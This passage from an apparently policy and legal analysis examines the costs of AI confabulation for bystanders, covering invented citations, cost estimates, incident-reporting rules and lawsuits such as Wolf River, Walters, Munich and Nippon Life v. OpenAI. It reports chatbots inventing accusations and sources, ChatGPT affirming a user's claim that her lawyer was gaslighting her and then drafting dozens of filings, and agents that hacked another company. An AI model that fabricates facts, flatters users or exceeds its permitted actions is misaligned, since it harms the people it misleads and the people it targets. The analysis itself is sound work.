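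The share of invented links ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search to 13.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in its "deep research" mode, which writes long reports. Claude gave about six links per answer and Gemini 113, so Claude invented about one link in every five answers and Gemini about 15 in every report. Gemini's rate was about four times Claude's per link but almost eighty times Claude's per answer, and only the per-answer figure fits the cost formula.

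All ten systems are now old, and the rate depends on the product as well as the model. In a later test of 435 questions, 16.0% of GPT-5.1's links were dead, but the share fell to 0.6% when Rao and colleagues gave the model a tool for checking its links. The 16.0% also depends on the method, since a larger run that classified links somewhat differently had found 8.5% for the same model.

Each of these tests ends when the model answers. The contents list of Anthropic's card includes a section on factual hallucinations but none on the work they create for other people. Developers could learn more from real traffic. OpenAI already runs automated monitors for misaligned behaviour on all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers. Checking a sample of that traffic for nonexistent links, books and software packages would probably be easier, and would show how often the model invents them in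 ordinary use.

### What users let through

Zhao and colleagues found pass-through rates for arXiv's moderators and for journals, which screen papers after authors submit them. Calculating the authors' own pass-through rate would require knowing how many invented references chatbots had offered them.

Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they suggested. In August 2025, 0.39% of references in arXiv papers were invented. The lower rate does not show that authors check carefully, because most references never came from a chatbot.

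Suppose models invent a fifth of the references they suggest. If authors got 10% of their references from chatbots, 2% of all references would have been false before anyone checked, and about one in five of those would have survived. If authors got only 3% from chatbots, 0.6% would have been false before checking, and about two in three would have survived. The audit fits both cases equally well, because each leaves about 0.4% of all references false.

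Pass-through must also vary greatly with the subject. Someone who reads about a cheap pizza is likely to ask for it, whereas few people open all 113 links in a long report. A study could measure pass-through directly by asking volunteers to share their conversations and tracking whether they dropped each invented item, checked it or sent it to somebody else.

### Counts of events

Most existing records count events. Charlotin's database counts court decisions, the citation audits count references, and the Library of Virginia's 15% is a share of emails. The time each event takes varies widely. One bad security report took the curl team between 1.5 and 12 hours, while a librarian who already knows that *Tidewater Dreams* is fake can answer the next request for it in about a minute. If the number of events doubles, the total hours spent on them may rise by much more or much less.

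Records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI, may contain little detail. Report 6848, for example, is the text of Roth's article on the Michigan librarians. The article describes a growing number of requests for documents that don't exist, but doesn't give the number of requests or the time they took. Databases built from the news also depend on what journalists find new or striking, so they are likely to miss requests for invented articles once these become routine.

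Large single losses are easier to record than small losses spread across many people. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) opens with examples such as a $25.6 million scam and the accidental deletion of all of a company's code. If 100,000 people each lose ten minutes, they lose nearly 17,000 hours in total, but none of them has much reason to file a report.

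#### Why the counts can mislead

A court decision enters Charlotin's database only after somebody has caught the fabrication. Most of the fabricated references in published papers were not caught before publication, and many have not yet wasted anyone's time. Adding the two counts together would therefore not measure the total burden.

The count also depends on how hard people look, which changes over time. If lawyers file 1,000 invented citations every quarter, and courts and opponents catch 20% of them one year and 40% the next, the count doubles even though the number filed stays the same. Checking tools have spread, which should have pushed the count up, so the recent fall in Charlotin's quarterly figures is somewhat more convincing as evidence of a real decline. On the other hand, judges who have seen many fakes may no longer write about each one, which would lower the count.

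Counts of AI-written text, such as the Library of Virginia's 15% and Shah and Levy's figures on court complaints, can rise while the number of invented sources falls. The library's figure also leaves out any patron who copied an invented title onto a paper slip. Anyone who uses such counts to measure confabulation could easily be wrong about the direction of the trend as well as its size.

### What 146,932 invented references might cost

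The best starting point for an estimate in money is the 146,932 invented references that Zhao and colleagues estimated for 2025 in four collections of papers. They think the true number is very likely higher. Turning it into a cost takes three more numbers:

> cost = references × people who check each one × minutes per check ÷ 60 × cost per hour

The low, middle and high values below are assumptions, chosen to be wide enough that the truth probably lies somewhere between the extremes.

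| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who check each reference | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
| Minutes per check | 5 | 20 | 60 |
| Cost per hour | $25 | $50 | $100 |
| Total hours | 1,224 | 48,977 | 734,660 |
| Total cost | $31,000 | $2.4 million | $73 million |

A value of 0.1 means that nobody looks up nine out of ten of the references. A value of 5 could mean that an editor, a reviewer, two readers and a librarian each look up the same reference. Five minutes is enough to open the journal issue and see that the article isn't there, and an hour is enough to search several databases and email the supposed author. The hourly costs range from that of a junior library assistant to that of a senior doctor or professor.

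The highest total is 2,400 times the lowest, mostly because of the range in the number of people who check. With the other two assumptions at their middle values, changing this number alone moves the total from about $245,000 to $12.2 million. Changing only the minutes moves it from $612,000 to $7.3 million, and changing only the hourly cost moves it from $1.2 million to $4.9 million.

The three assumptions are unlikely to all be at their lowest or highest at once. If they vary independently, the usual rule for combining such uncertainties gives a narrower range of roughly $150,000 to $19 million, which is still too wide to base a payment on. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists hallucinations among AI's possible external costs and names measurement as one of the main difficulties in taxing such costs.

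In the middle case, each invented reference costs about $17, so Hall's payment to Stewart would cover more than 1,000 of them. The cost per item is probably much lower for references than for court filings, because an opposing lawyer cannot ignore a doubtful precedent the way a reader can usually ignore a doubtful reference.

The estimate leaves out the cost of the time people spend checking references that turn out to be real, which could easily be larger than the cost it includes. In August 2025, about one in 370 references in PubMed Central was made up. An editor who spent a minute checking each reference by hand would take about six hours to find each fake, which comes to more than $300 at the middle hourly cost. Software makes this much cheaper, though somebody still has to deal with its false alarms.

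It also leaves out harm from believing a false reference, and real references that do not support the claims they are cited for. Zhao and colleagues consider these mismatched citations more common and harder to detect.

### Why vendors have no such estimate

The burden on one business is fairly easy to estimate. Kristy Probert's hotel in Tasmania received about five calls a day about hot springs that don't exist. At an assumed three minutes each, those calls took about seven and a half hours a month, plus the time spent on visitors who turned up in person. Nobody knows how many businesses have had a similar month, and the total would be a thousand times larger if it were one in a thousand than if it were one in a million.

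Zhao and colleagues could compare the reference lists of millions of papers with large indexes of real papers. No archive holds the phone calls that pizzerias receive, though, and no index lists every offer and feature that businesses have. A chatbot's answer may also differ from one user to the next and leave no public trace. The known cases come from owners who complained publicly or whose stories interested a journalist, so they are a poor guide to the average business.

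A vendor estimate would need a baseline too. Customers asked for expired offers and confused one company's product with another's long before ChatGPT, but few small businesses probably kept records of this, so it is hard to tell how many of today's mistaken calls AI has added. Some vendors may not be worse off at all. Soundslice gained new users from a feature that AI had invented, a kind of benefit that journals don't get from invented references.

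### What officials ask developers to report

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. Within the code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced models. It lists a tendency to "hallucinate" among possible sources of systemic risk, meaning risk that can spread widely across the EU. But it specifies only four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

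Developers who sign the Code promise to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Each report must describe the harm and who suffered it, so it could include the number of hours people lost. But an afternoon that a librarian spends looking for an invented article is very unlikely to count as serious harm, so the developer would not have to report it.

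The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025 (MLex, *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, 2025). Under the Code, developers should also tell users and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents. Developers could use these channels to collect small complaints from bystanders with little effort if they also accepted reports of minor losses.

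Article 73 of the AI Act creates a separate duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems, such as certain tools for hiring or policing. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), which contains draft guidelines on this duty, seeks to align it with the incident reporting framework of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Alignment could make records easier to compare, but it would not bring ordinary chatbots into the high-risk category.

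*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that the Act has a gap here, because it defines systemic risk as risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which tend to hallucinate less than older ones. The paper sees at best a narrow case for bringing hallucinations under this definition on the argument that advanced models' errors are more convincing and so do more harm in total. It favors dropping the restriction to the most advanced models. It also notes that the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, can apply to false AI statements about elections or individuals.

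The argument for treating hallucinations as systemic rests mainly on damage to public trust and democratic debate. Lost working time fits that argument less well, though it may better fit the Act's requirement of an effect on the EU market. A broader definition would produce the missing figures only if regulators also asked for hours lost or let developers report many small losses together.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act also requires developers to report only serious incidents, such as those involving death, bodily injury or catastrophic risk. Statistics offices are better placed to measure small losses of time, but their usual tools are too coarse. A time-use survey, in which people keep a diary of their day, generally records paid work as a single activity, so the half hour a librarian spends looking for an invented title would be recorded only as paid work.

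### How to measure the hours

A fairly small study could replace the weakest assumptions with data. It would sample libraries, court clerks' offices and support desks at random, because offices that volunteer are more likely to already have a problem with AI. For a few weeks, staff would tag each request that names a specific item, such as an article, a precedent or a product feature. They would record whether they found it and how many minutes everyone involved spent looking.

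Staff would also ask where the person came across the item. This open question is better than asking whether the person used AI, because some people would hide that and others would not know.

The study needs a baseline because people have always asked for things that don't exist. Libraries could take old emails and interlibrary loan requests from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and repeat the searches under the same rules. Old records seldom include the minutes, so staff would have to time the repeated searches. The extra burden is then:

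> extra minutes = (failed searches now × minutes each) − (failed searches before × minutes each)

Suppose that staff now fail to find 60 items per 1,000 requests and spend 25 minutes searching for each, whereas they used to fail to find 30 and spend 20 minutes on each. Failed searches would then take 900 more minutes, or 15 more hours, per 1,000 requests. People's answers about where they found the reference to each item would help to show how much of that increase came from chatbots and how much from other causes, such as worse catalogues.

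If about 3% of requests concern items that don't exist, a sample of roughly 1,100 requests is enough to measure that share to within one percentage point. Requests to the same library tend to resemble one another, so a real study would need more, perhaps several thousand across 30 or 40 libraries. It should also cover term time and holidays, because students send many of the requests.

Measuring fake citations in court filings takes an extra step, since clerks may overlook some. Researchers could draw a random sample of briefs, run every citation through software and check the doubtful ones by hand. They could then compare the fakes they found with those the court and the opposing side had noticed, to see what share gets caught. Knowing that share would make Charlotin's counts far more useful. Opposing lawyers already record their time in small units, so law firms could add a billing code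 for checking whether a cited case exists.

Support desks are in some ways the easiest place to start, because many use software that logs each customer's message and how long it stays open. To count requests about features or offers that don't exist, staff would only need to tag them. They would still have to time a sample, because a message can stay open while no one is working on it. They should also record whether the customer bought something, so that the study could subtract any gain.

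People who know someone is timing them may search longer than usual, and those who dislike AI may blame it too readily. A second person could review a sample of the tags without seeing the first person's decisions. The results for libraries and courts could then be scaled up, since there are reasonably complete national lists of both. For businesses, the sample would have to come from a general business register, and most of the firms on it might report no such calls.

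## Claims against developers for false statements about a person or business

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, is one of the few businesses that can show what an invented AI answer cost it, because it has a list of cancelled contracts. In September 2024, its managers looked the company up on Google and found an AI-written statement that the state's attorney general was suing it over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued Wolf River. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Google listed four sources for the claim, but none of them reported a lawsuit against Wolf River. One was a press release about lawsuits against other solar companies.

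In March 2025, one Wolf River customer cancelled a $39,680 order after finding mentions of lawsuits on Google. Two days later, another cancelled a $150,000 contract, even though the company's chief executive had explained that the claim was false. A non-profit then ended projects worth $174,044. Wolf River sued Google that month, mainly for defamation, a false statement that damages the reputation of an identifiable person or business.

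Defamation is the best-developed claim that a bystander can bring against a developer. The victim needs no contract with the developer and need not have relied on the false statement. Jake Moffatt could claim against Air Canada because he was its customer and had acted on its chatbot's answer. Wolf River's customers believed what Google's AI wrote about the company, although the company itself never did.

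### What the victim has to prove

The rules vary by country and by US state, but a victim in the United States generally has to prove a false statement of fact, publication, fault and harm.

The statement must refer to the victim, damage the victim's reputation, and be something a reasonable reader would take as fact, which excludes jokes and obvious exaggerations. When a model produces the statement, the main dispute is whether a reader who has seen warnings about errors would still take it as fact.

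Publication means that the statement reached at least one person other than the victim. This is easy to show for a newspaper, which prints the same words for all its readers. A chatbot writes each answer for one user, and the company usually holds the only full record of those answers. Victims who find a falsehood by typing in their own names have not shown that anyone else received it.

The fault a victim must prove depends on who the victim is. A private person or business normally has to show negligence, a lack of reasonable care. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, a public figure has had to show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Actual malice does not require ill will. Because a model's state of mind has no settled legal meaning, the victim has to show what people at the company knew or failed to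 do.

Harm can include lost sales, a damaged reputation or distress. Some states presume harm when an accusation is especially serious, a doctrine called defamation per se. Others, such as Tennessee, require evidence of harm, which can include emotional distress.

Wolf River's case is strong on publication and harm, because named customers read the statement and left. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) notes that the company does not appear to be a public figure, so it would need to prove only negligence. Google said publicly that "with any new technology, mistakes can happen" and that it had acted quickly to fix this one. But PPC Land reports that a Google search still produced the false claim in November 2025.

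The amount of damages is harder to prove. Wolf River told Google that it had lost $24.7 million in 2024, and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. It has documented about $388,000 in terminated contracts, less than 2% of the 2024 figure. For the rest, it would have to show that other customers stayed away because of Google's answer rather than, say, a competitor's price. These causes can overlap, since its chief executive says competitors mentioned the invented lawsuit to potential clients.

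Google tried to move the case from state to federal court, where large companies often prefer to defend themselves. On January 9, 2026, ten months into the case, Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to the Minnesota state court because Google had missed a 30-day deadline. By then, only the question of which court would hear the case had been decided.

### Why OpenAI won in Georgia

Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had been accused of embezzling money from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. A journalist named Riehl, who sat on the group's board, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the group. Riehl was suspicious of the answer, and within 90 minutes he knew that the accusation was invented. Walters could not point to any lost customers. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett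 County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the judge's reasons. She first held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. The lawsuit was newer than ChatGPT's training data, ChatGPT had repeatedly warned Riehl about errors, he had seen it invent things before, and he did not believe the accusation. This reasoning depends heavily on Riehl being an unusually well-informed reader. A homeowner comparing solar installers has no similar reason to doubt what appears at the top of Google's search results.

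Cason also found no negligence. Walters had argued that OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT at all, knowing it would sometimes invent things. She replied that this argument would make OpenAI liable for every mistake "no matter the care it took", which is strict liability. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and he did not rebut an expert who called OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors industry-leading.

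OpenAI has a strong argument that releasing a model that sometimes makes false statements is not negligent in itself. Newspaper publishers know they will sometimes print something false, and courts do not call them negligent for publishing at all. OpenAI also cannot have a person read each answer before the user sees it, though newspapers do have editors who read their stories, which limits the comparison. According to Goldman's blog, OpenAI is also so dominant that it essentially sets the industry standard by which a court would judge it. A better-prepared claimant could name a specific precaution, such as making the model search for a source before it accuses a named person of a crime, and have an expert testify that a careful developer would have taken it.

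OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) called Walters a nationally known public figure, and Cason agreed. As the ABA Journal reports, she held that OpenAI would therefore have won even if it had been negligent, because it had not acted with actual malice. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no actual damages, and he could not seek punitive damages because he had never asked for a correction.

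The ruling rests on many separate grounds, and Walters offered little evidence on any of them, so it is a poor guide to how a stronger case would end. For other developers, the most important part is the weight Cason gave to warnings. If a warning is enough to defeat a claim, as noted on Goldman's blog, lawsuits over AI defamation have little prospect of success. Readers would also have to check the output themselves. Riehl spent some of his own time doing so, and his scepticism protected Walters's reputation and helped OpenAI's defence.

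### The Munich injunction

A German court took a very different view of checking. In January 2026, Google's search box suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (German for a scam) when people typed the name of a Munich publisher's online shop. The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes", described the signs of the supposed scam and told readers what to do about it. Google's AI had connected the publisher and one of its subsidiaries with unrelated companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning that did not mention either publisher.

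The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and directed the lawyers to an online form, which they completed. A similar overview still appeared on February 10, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. On May 28, Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), issued an injunction in case 26 O 869/26 prohibiting Google from repeating eight of the ten claims the publisher had complained about and seven of the nine the subsidiary had. Each violation can lead to a fine of up to €250,000, which would go to the state, not the publishers.

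Google could rely on earlier rulings by Germany's highest civil court that a search engine cannot reasonably vet every page it lists, so it has to act only when someone points out an obvious violation. Google argued that an AI Overview is another way of displaying third-party content. It said that the links show readers where the information comes from and that readers know not to trust AI blindly. Google also produced real customer complaints about the publishers, including some about paid subscriptions that never arrived and unjustified demands for payment. On this view, the overview summarized the publishers' existing reputation, though clumsily.

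LG München I held that the overview was Google's own statement. The AI had produced its own wording and headings, and some of its claims appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had chosen to offer the feature and was the only party with control over the algorithms. It could also check an overview against its source pages without contacting anyone, whereas it cannot check that way whether a third party's website is accurate. The customer reviews did not support Google's defence, because Google had not shown that they were true and none described people being tricked into subscriptions.

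The judges accepted that readers might be able to check the links, but held that this did not excuse the false statement. In the same way, German law already allows a publisher to be held liable for a false headline even if the article inside the paper corrects it. The judges added that the overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to treat them as unreliable and open every link. This answers Google's argument well, because the feature saves readers time only if most of them do not check.

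They also pointed out that the publishers had nobody else to sue. When a search engine lists a defamatory article, the victim can sue its author, but no third party had written that these publishers were connected with the other companies. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, victims of less obvious fabrications would have no remedy.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. The theory had some precedent. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could in principle be liable for a false overview, but refused surgeons an injunction because it did not think the overview they complained about was false when read in full.

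#### What the publishers recovered

The judgment contrasts less with Georgia than it first appears, because an injunction in Germany requires no fault. The publishers did not ask for damages, which would generally have required them to prove at least negligence, so the ruling does not establish that Google would have to pay for lost sales.

Google must pay 80% of the court costs and of the publishers' lawyers' fees. Each publisher pays 10% of the court costs, 10% of Google's lawyers' fees and the remaining 20% of its own. In an American court, each side would normally have paid its own lawyers. Germany's cost rules make suing there more attractive to a small business that has lost little money but wants a false statement to stop, although the business may have to pay a share of Google's costs if it loses.

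Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reported in June that the ruling was not yet final and that Google had said it would appeal. A higher court might give more weight to warnings. The Munich judges noted that the overview gave no sign that its contents might be unreliable, so a prominent notice could improve Google's position, though Google might still lose under the reasoning about headlines.

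### Starbuck and the effect of a complaint

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google in Delaware for $15 million over 22 statements by its AI tools. These included invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true. Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case on July 24, 2026 (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026).

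Google's best argument was that Starbuck had not said who saw the statements. His complaint relies partly on Google's chatbot, which allegedly told him that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he could not claim the chatbot constantly makes things up and then ask the court to believe this number. Google seems right about the evidence, because a chatbot does not normally have access to other people's conversations, so the number is probably another confabulation. But at this stage Delaware courts ask only whether a claim is possible, not probable, and Adams would not rule out that the chatbot was correct. Starbuck also says that two people approached him about false claims they had received from Google's AI. He has not named them, and Adams acknowledged that Starbuck may struggle to prove publication later.

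Because Starbuck is a public figure, he also has to prove actual malice. He argues, among other things, that the chatbot admitted to a "deliberate, engineered" bias against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this theory. Adams called the theory "sensational" but declined to disregard it before the parties had exchanged evidence. The theory has the same weakness as the user count, since the chatbot is the source for both.

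Starbuck's letters to Google are a more promising basis for his claim. Google's legal department received them on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and the first of the 22 statements appeared on August 14. If the letters identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible, those people may have known what the AI was saying about him and let it continue. Adams had not seen the letters, so this is only a possibility, and Starbuck will eventually have to prove it by "clear and convincing" evidence. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports Google's response that his claims mostly concerned errors by Bard, an earlier chatbot, which it had addressed in 2023. However, all of the statements he is suing over date from August to October 2025.

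Any victim can send a complaint, so making developers liable for ignoring one would help many people who cannot prove anything else about a company's state of mind. But developers cannot delete a false sentence from a model as they could from a web page, and blocking one wording may leave others. Google told the Munich court that the disputed overview no longer appeared, but this did not satisfy the judges because Google had not given a binding promise and could not rule out that the text would return. A developer can filter answers about a named person or have the model decline to discuss accusations against them, though doing this too much would make the model needlessly cautious.

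*Keene v. Google*, a federal case in Illinois, also centers on errors repeated after a complaint. James Keene, an author and television producer, says AI Overviews falsely described him as serving a life sentence and attributed this to a Wikipedia article that did not contain the claim. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a judge let part of the case proceed in September. Keene's amended complaint of October 14 alleges that false statements continued into late September 2026, long after he had told Google about them.

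If Starbuck's case continues, his lawyers can ask for Google's records of what its AI generated about him for other users. Those records could show how many people saw a particular falsehood, which outsiders almost never learn. But the case may settle first. Starbuck settled a similar case against Meta in August 2025, and Meta took him on as an adviser. Nina Brown, a media law professor at Syracuse University quoted by PPC Land, expects companies to settle when they look likely to lose. Settlements compensate some victims but set no precedent for later cases.

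### Does Section 230 protect text that a model writes?

Google argued for dismissing Starbuck's case on the grounds of publication, malice and damages. It did not invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in those arguments. Section 230, a 1996 US law, protects online services from liability for what other people post. It bars courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". If a Facebook user falsely accuses a neighbour of theft, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not Facebook, even if Facebook ignores a request to remove the post.

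Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Whether the law protects an AI developer therefore depends on whether the text its model composes counts as information provided by someone else.

Developers have a reasonable case that Section 230 sometimes protects them. A model learns from text that other people wrote, and an AI Overview summarises other people's pages. US courts have long protected search engines that show extracts from websites, and sites that edit users' posts without changing their meaning. If a newspaper falsely reports that a company is a fraud and an overview repeats this accurately, the overview is much like an extract. Section 230 also ends many lawsuits early, which matters because even winning can be expensive. OpenAI had at least six lawyers from three firms in *Walters*,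 although the plaintiff didn't claim any actual loss.

The argument is much weaker when the model has invented the accusation. A company counts as a content provider if it is responsible for even part of the content. In a 2008 case against the housing website Roommates.com, a federal appeals court held that a service loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Wolf River says the harmful part of Google's statement was the connection between the company and the lawsuit, which no source had made. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested that AI-generated text may fall outside the law's protection, but his remark was not a ruling.

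Section 230 therefore probably protects developers least when a model confabulates, and more when it accurately summarises other people's false statements. The Munich court drew a similar line when it emphasised claims that none of the linked pages contained. Many answers, such as one that exaggerates a real complaint, will fall between the two, and US courts have not settled how to treat them. *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* (Bhardwaj, 2026) urges US courts to hold the companies accountable. If courts extended Section 230 to everything a model writes, they would block most other civil claims over its text as well as defamation claims.

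### False statements that damage nobody's reputation

One claim the Munich court declined to prohibit was that the publishers worked with a debt collection company. Businesses commonly do this, so the judges did not consider the statement damaging enough to make Google prove it was true. The publishers had to prove it was false, and they had not.

Many of the confabulations that create work for bystanders do even less damage to anyone's reputation. ChatGPT credited Soundslice with a useful feature, and Google's AI credited Stefanina's with generous prices. A dental journal cited Guillaume Cabanac for a nonexistent paper in *Nature*, where most scientists would like to publish. Customers did shout at Stefanina's staff, but they did so because the restaurant would not honour the prices, not because Google had accused it of anything.

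A defamatory answer can also create work for people who have no claim of their own. Some of Google's answers about Wolf River included advice to complain to the Minnesota attorney general, and Wolf River says several customers did. Staff there presumably had to read the complaints, but only Wolf River can sue for defamation because the damaging accusation was against it.

A library has no claim either. If a chatbot falsely tells a patron that Isabel Allende wrote *Tidewater Dreams*, a librarian may spend an hour looking for it. The library loses that staff time, but the answer does not defame the library because it does not mention it.

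## Claims against developers for wasted time and money

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America wants OpenAI to pay for the hours its lawyers spent answering court papers that ChatGPT had drafted. It sued in federal court in Chicago on March 4, 2026, asking for $300,000 in compensatory damages and $10 million in punitive damages (Nippon Life, 2026). Its claim is mainly for legal costs, whereas Wolf River sued Google over lost business. The account that follows is Nippon Life's, and no court has yet tested most of it.

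### Eighty-seven filings and one invented case

Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance with Nippon Life through her employer, Nippon Express USA, a separate company. In 2019 Nippon Life approved her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. It stopped paying in November 2021, when it decided she was no longer disabled. She sued, and they settled in January 2024. She accepted a payment and gave up all claims connected with the policy, and the court dismissed her case with prejudice, meaning she could not bring it again.

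A year later, Dela Torre told her lawyer that she wanted to reopen the settlement, and he replied that she couldn't. She allegedly uploaded his reply to ChatGPT, asked whether he was gaslighting her, and was told that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case, arguing among other things that they had pressured her to sign a blank signature page. The judge denied the motion in February 2025, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". By then she had started a new case against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon Life to it.

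Nippon Life lists 21 further motions, eight notices and statements, and a subpoena in the first case. In the second, it lists 44 motions and similar papers, and 14 requests for judicial notice, which ask a judge to accept a fact without proof. One document appears on both lists for the second case, so the total for the two cases is 87. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026) gives a total of 74, which excludes the requests for judicial notice.

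One of those requests cited *Carr v. Gateway* as a 2013 ruling in which a federal court in South Carolina refused to send a benefits dispute to arbitration. Nippon Life's lawyers looked up the cited volume and page and found an overtime case and a discrimination case, neither of which discussed arbitration. When they asked ChatGPT about *Carr*, it gave the same false citation. The Illinois Supreme Court decided a real case of that name in 2011, about an arbitration clause in a computer company's terms of sale. The model may therefore have attached an invented court, year and page to a real name.

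This is the only invented precedent that Nippon Life identifies. If its lawyers had spent eight hours on it, at the roughly $350 an hour claimed in *Williams v. Honl*, the company would have paid about $2,800, less than 1% of the $300,000. There may have been other confabulations. Dela Torre asked the court to note four findings by regulators against Nippon Life, all of which the company calls false. Two were attributed to Japanese agencies that have no authority over it, though they may have taken action against its Japanese parent. ChatGPT may have invented the findings, or Dela Torre may have confused the two companies.

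Most of the burden came from the number of filings, which ChatGPT could write without inventing anything. Dela Torre issued a subpoena in a closed case and demanded the documents within five days. She also asked the court to make Nippon Life's lawyer prove that he was injured, after the judge had already given him extra time to recover. Even so, the case is the closest existing test of whether a developer must pay an outsider for wasted work.

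### Can OpenAI have intended the harm?

Nippon Life's main claim is tortious interference with a contract. In Illinois it has to prove that:

- a valid contract existed;
- OpenAI knew about it;
- OpenAI intentionally and unjustifiably induced Dela Torre to break it;
- she broke it as a result;
- Nippon Life suffered damage.

Nippon Life argues that OpenAI knew about the settlement because Dela Torre described it to ChatGPT. Its second claim is abuse of process, which requires an ulterior motive and an improper use of court procedure. Nippon Life alleges that Dela Torre filed the papers out of revenge and that OpenAI aided her.

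The third claim is that OpenAI practised law without a licence. Nippon Life bases it on an Illinois law that treats unlicensed practice as contempt of court. Kalish (2026) points out in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that a 1917 Illinois law banning corporations from providing legal services seems a more obvious fit, but Nippon Life did not use it.

In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports that the company argued ChatGPT is not a person and has no legal knowledge or skill. OpenAI said Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judges in her cases could decide whether her arguments were appropriate. It also argued that a program that predicts likely words cannot have the knowledge or intent that interference and abuse of process require.

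Nippon Life replied that it was suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a manufacturer is responsible for its tools. According to Kalish, Nippon Life argued that OpenAI had shown its intent through the way it trained the model, and had known about Dela Torre's conversations because it monitors chats. It also cited legal scholars who say AI agents show the persistence and adaptability that courts treat as signs of intent in people. OpenAI answered that persistence is not enough to show intent, which depends on whether the AI desired the outcome. Nippon Life then pointed to a report in which OpenAI described AI agents that had hacked another company as "hyperfocused" on a goal.

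Kalish thinks OpenAI contradicts itself by praising ChatGPT's legal help while calling it a mere predictor of words. But the two claims are consistent, since a calculator can be very useful without wanting anything. Even if ChatGPT has something like goals, helping Dela Torre with her case is a different goal from making her break a contract. Nippon Life also alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users engaged, but that would only show that OpenAI wanted her to keep chatting.

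What OpenAI's employees knew matters more. Nippon Life relies on *MDY v. Blizzard*, a 2010 appeal about a program that played World of Warcraft automatically, in breach of the game's terms. The program's maker knew which contract its customers were breaking, but OpenAI sells a general-purpose chatbot, and Nippon Life identifies no employee who read Dela Torre's conversations. Kaitlyn Stone, a lawyer quoted in The Indiana Lawyer's *Can ChatGPT practice law?*, sees significant problems with all three claims, partly because ChatGPT produces nothing until a user asks. The interference claim looks particularly weak for these reasons.

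The case was still pending on October 9, 2026. National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) notes that Nippon Life has not sued Dela Torre. She describes herself as impoverished, so Nippon Life would probably recover little even if a court ordered her to pay its legal fees.

Nippon Life chose claims that suit its loss, because American courts readily compensate lost money when someone inflicts the loss on purpose. But a victory would not help many other bystanders. Telling users about a Soundslice feature that didn't exist, as ChatGPT did, or sending a patron to a public library for an invented novel does not persuade anyone to break a contract or misuse a court. Soundslice and the library would have to argue that the developer was careless or sold a defective product.

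### Negligence and pure economic loss

To win in negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. The main obstacle for Soundslice and the library is that they suffered pure economic loss, meaning lost money or time that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to its property. If a careless driver hits a pedestrian, the driver has to pay for wages the pedestrian loses while recovering. If the driver instead hits a bridge and closes it, commuters who lose a day's wages generally get nothing.

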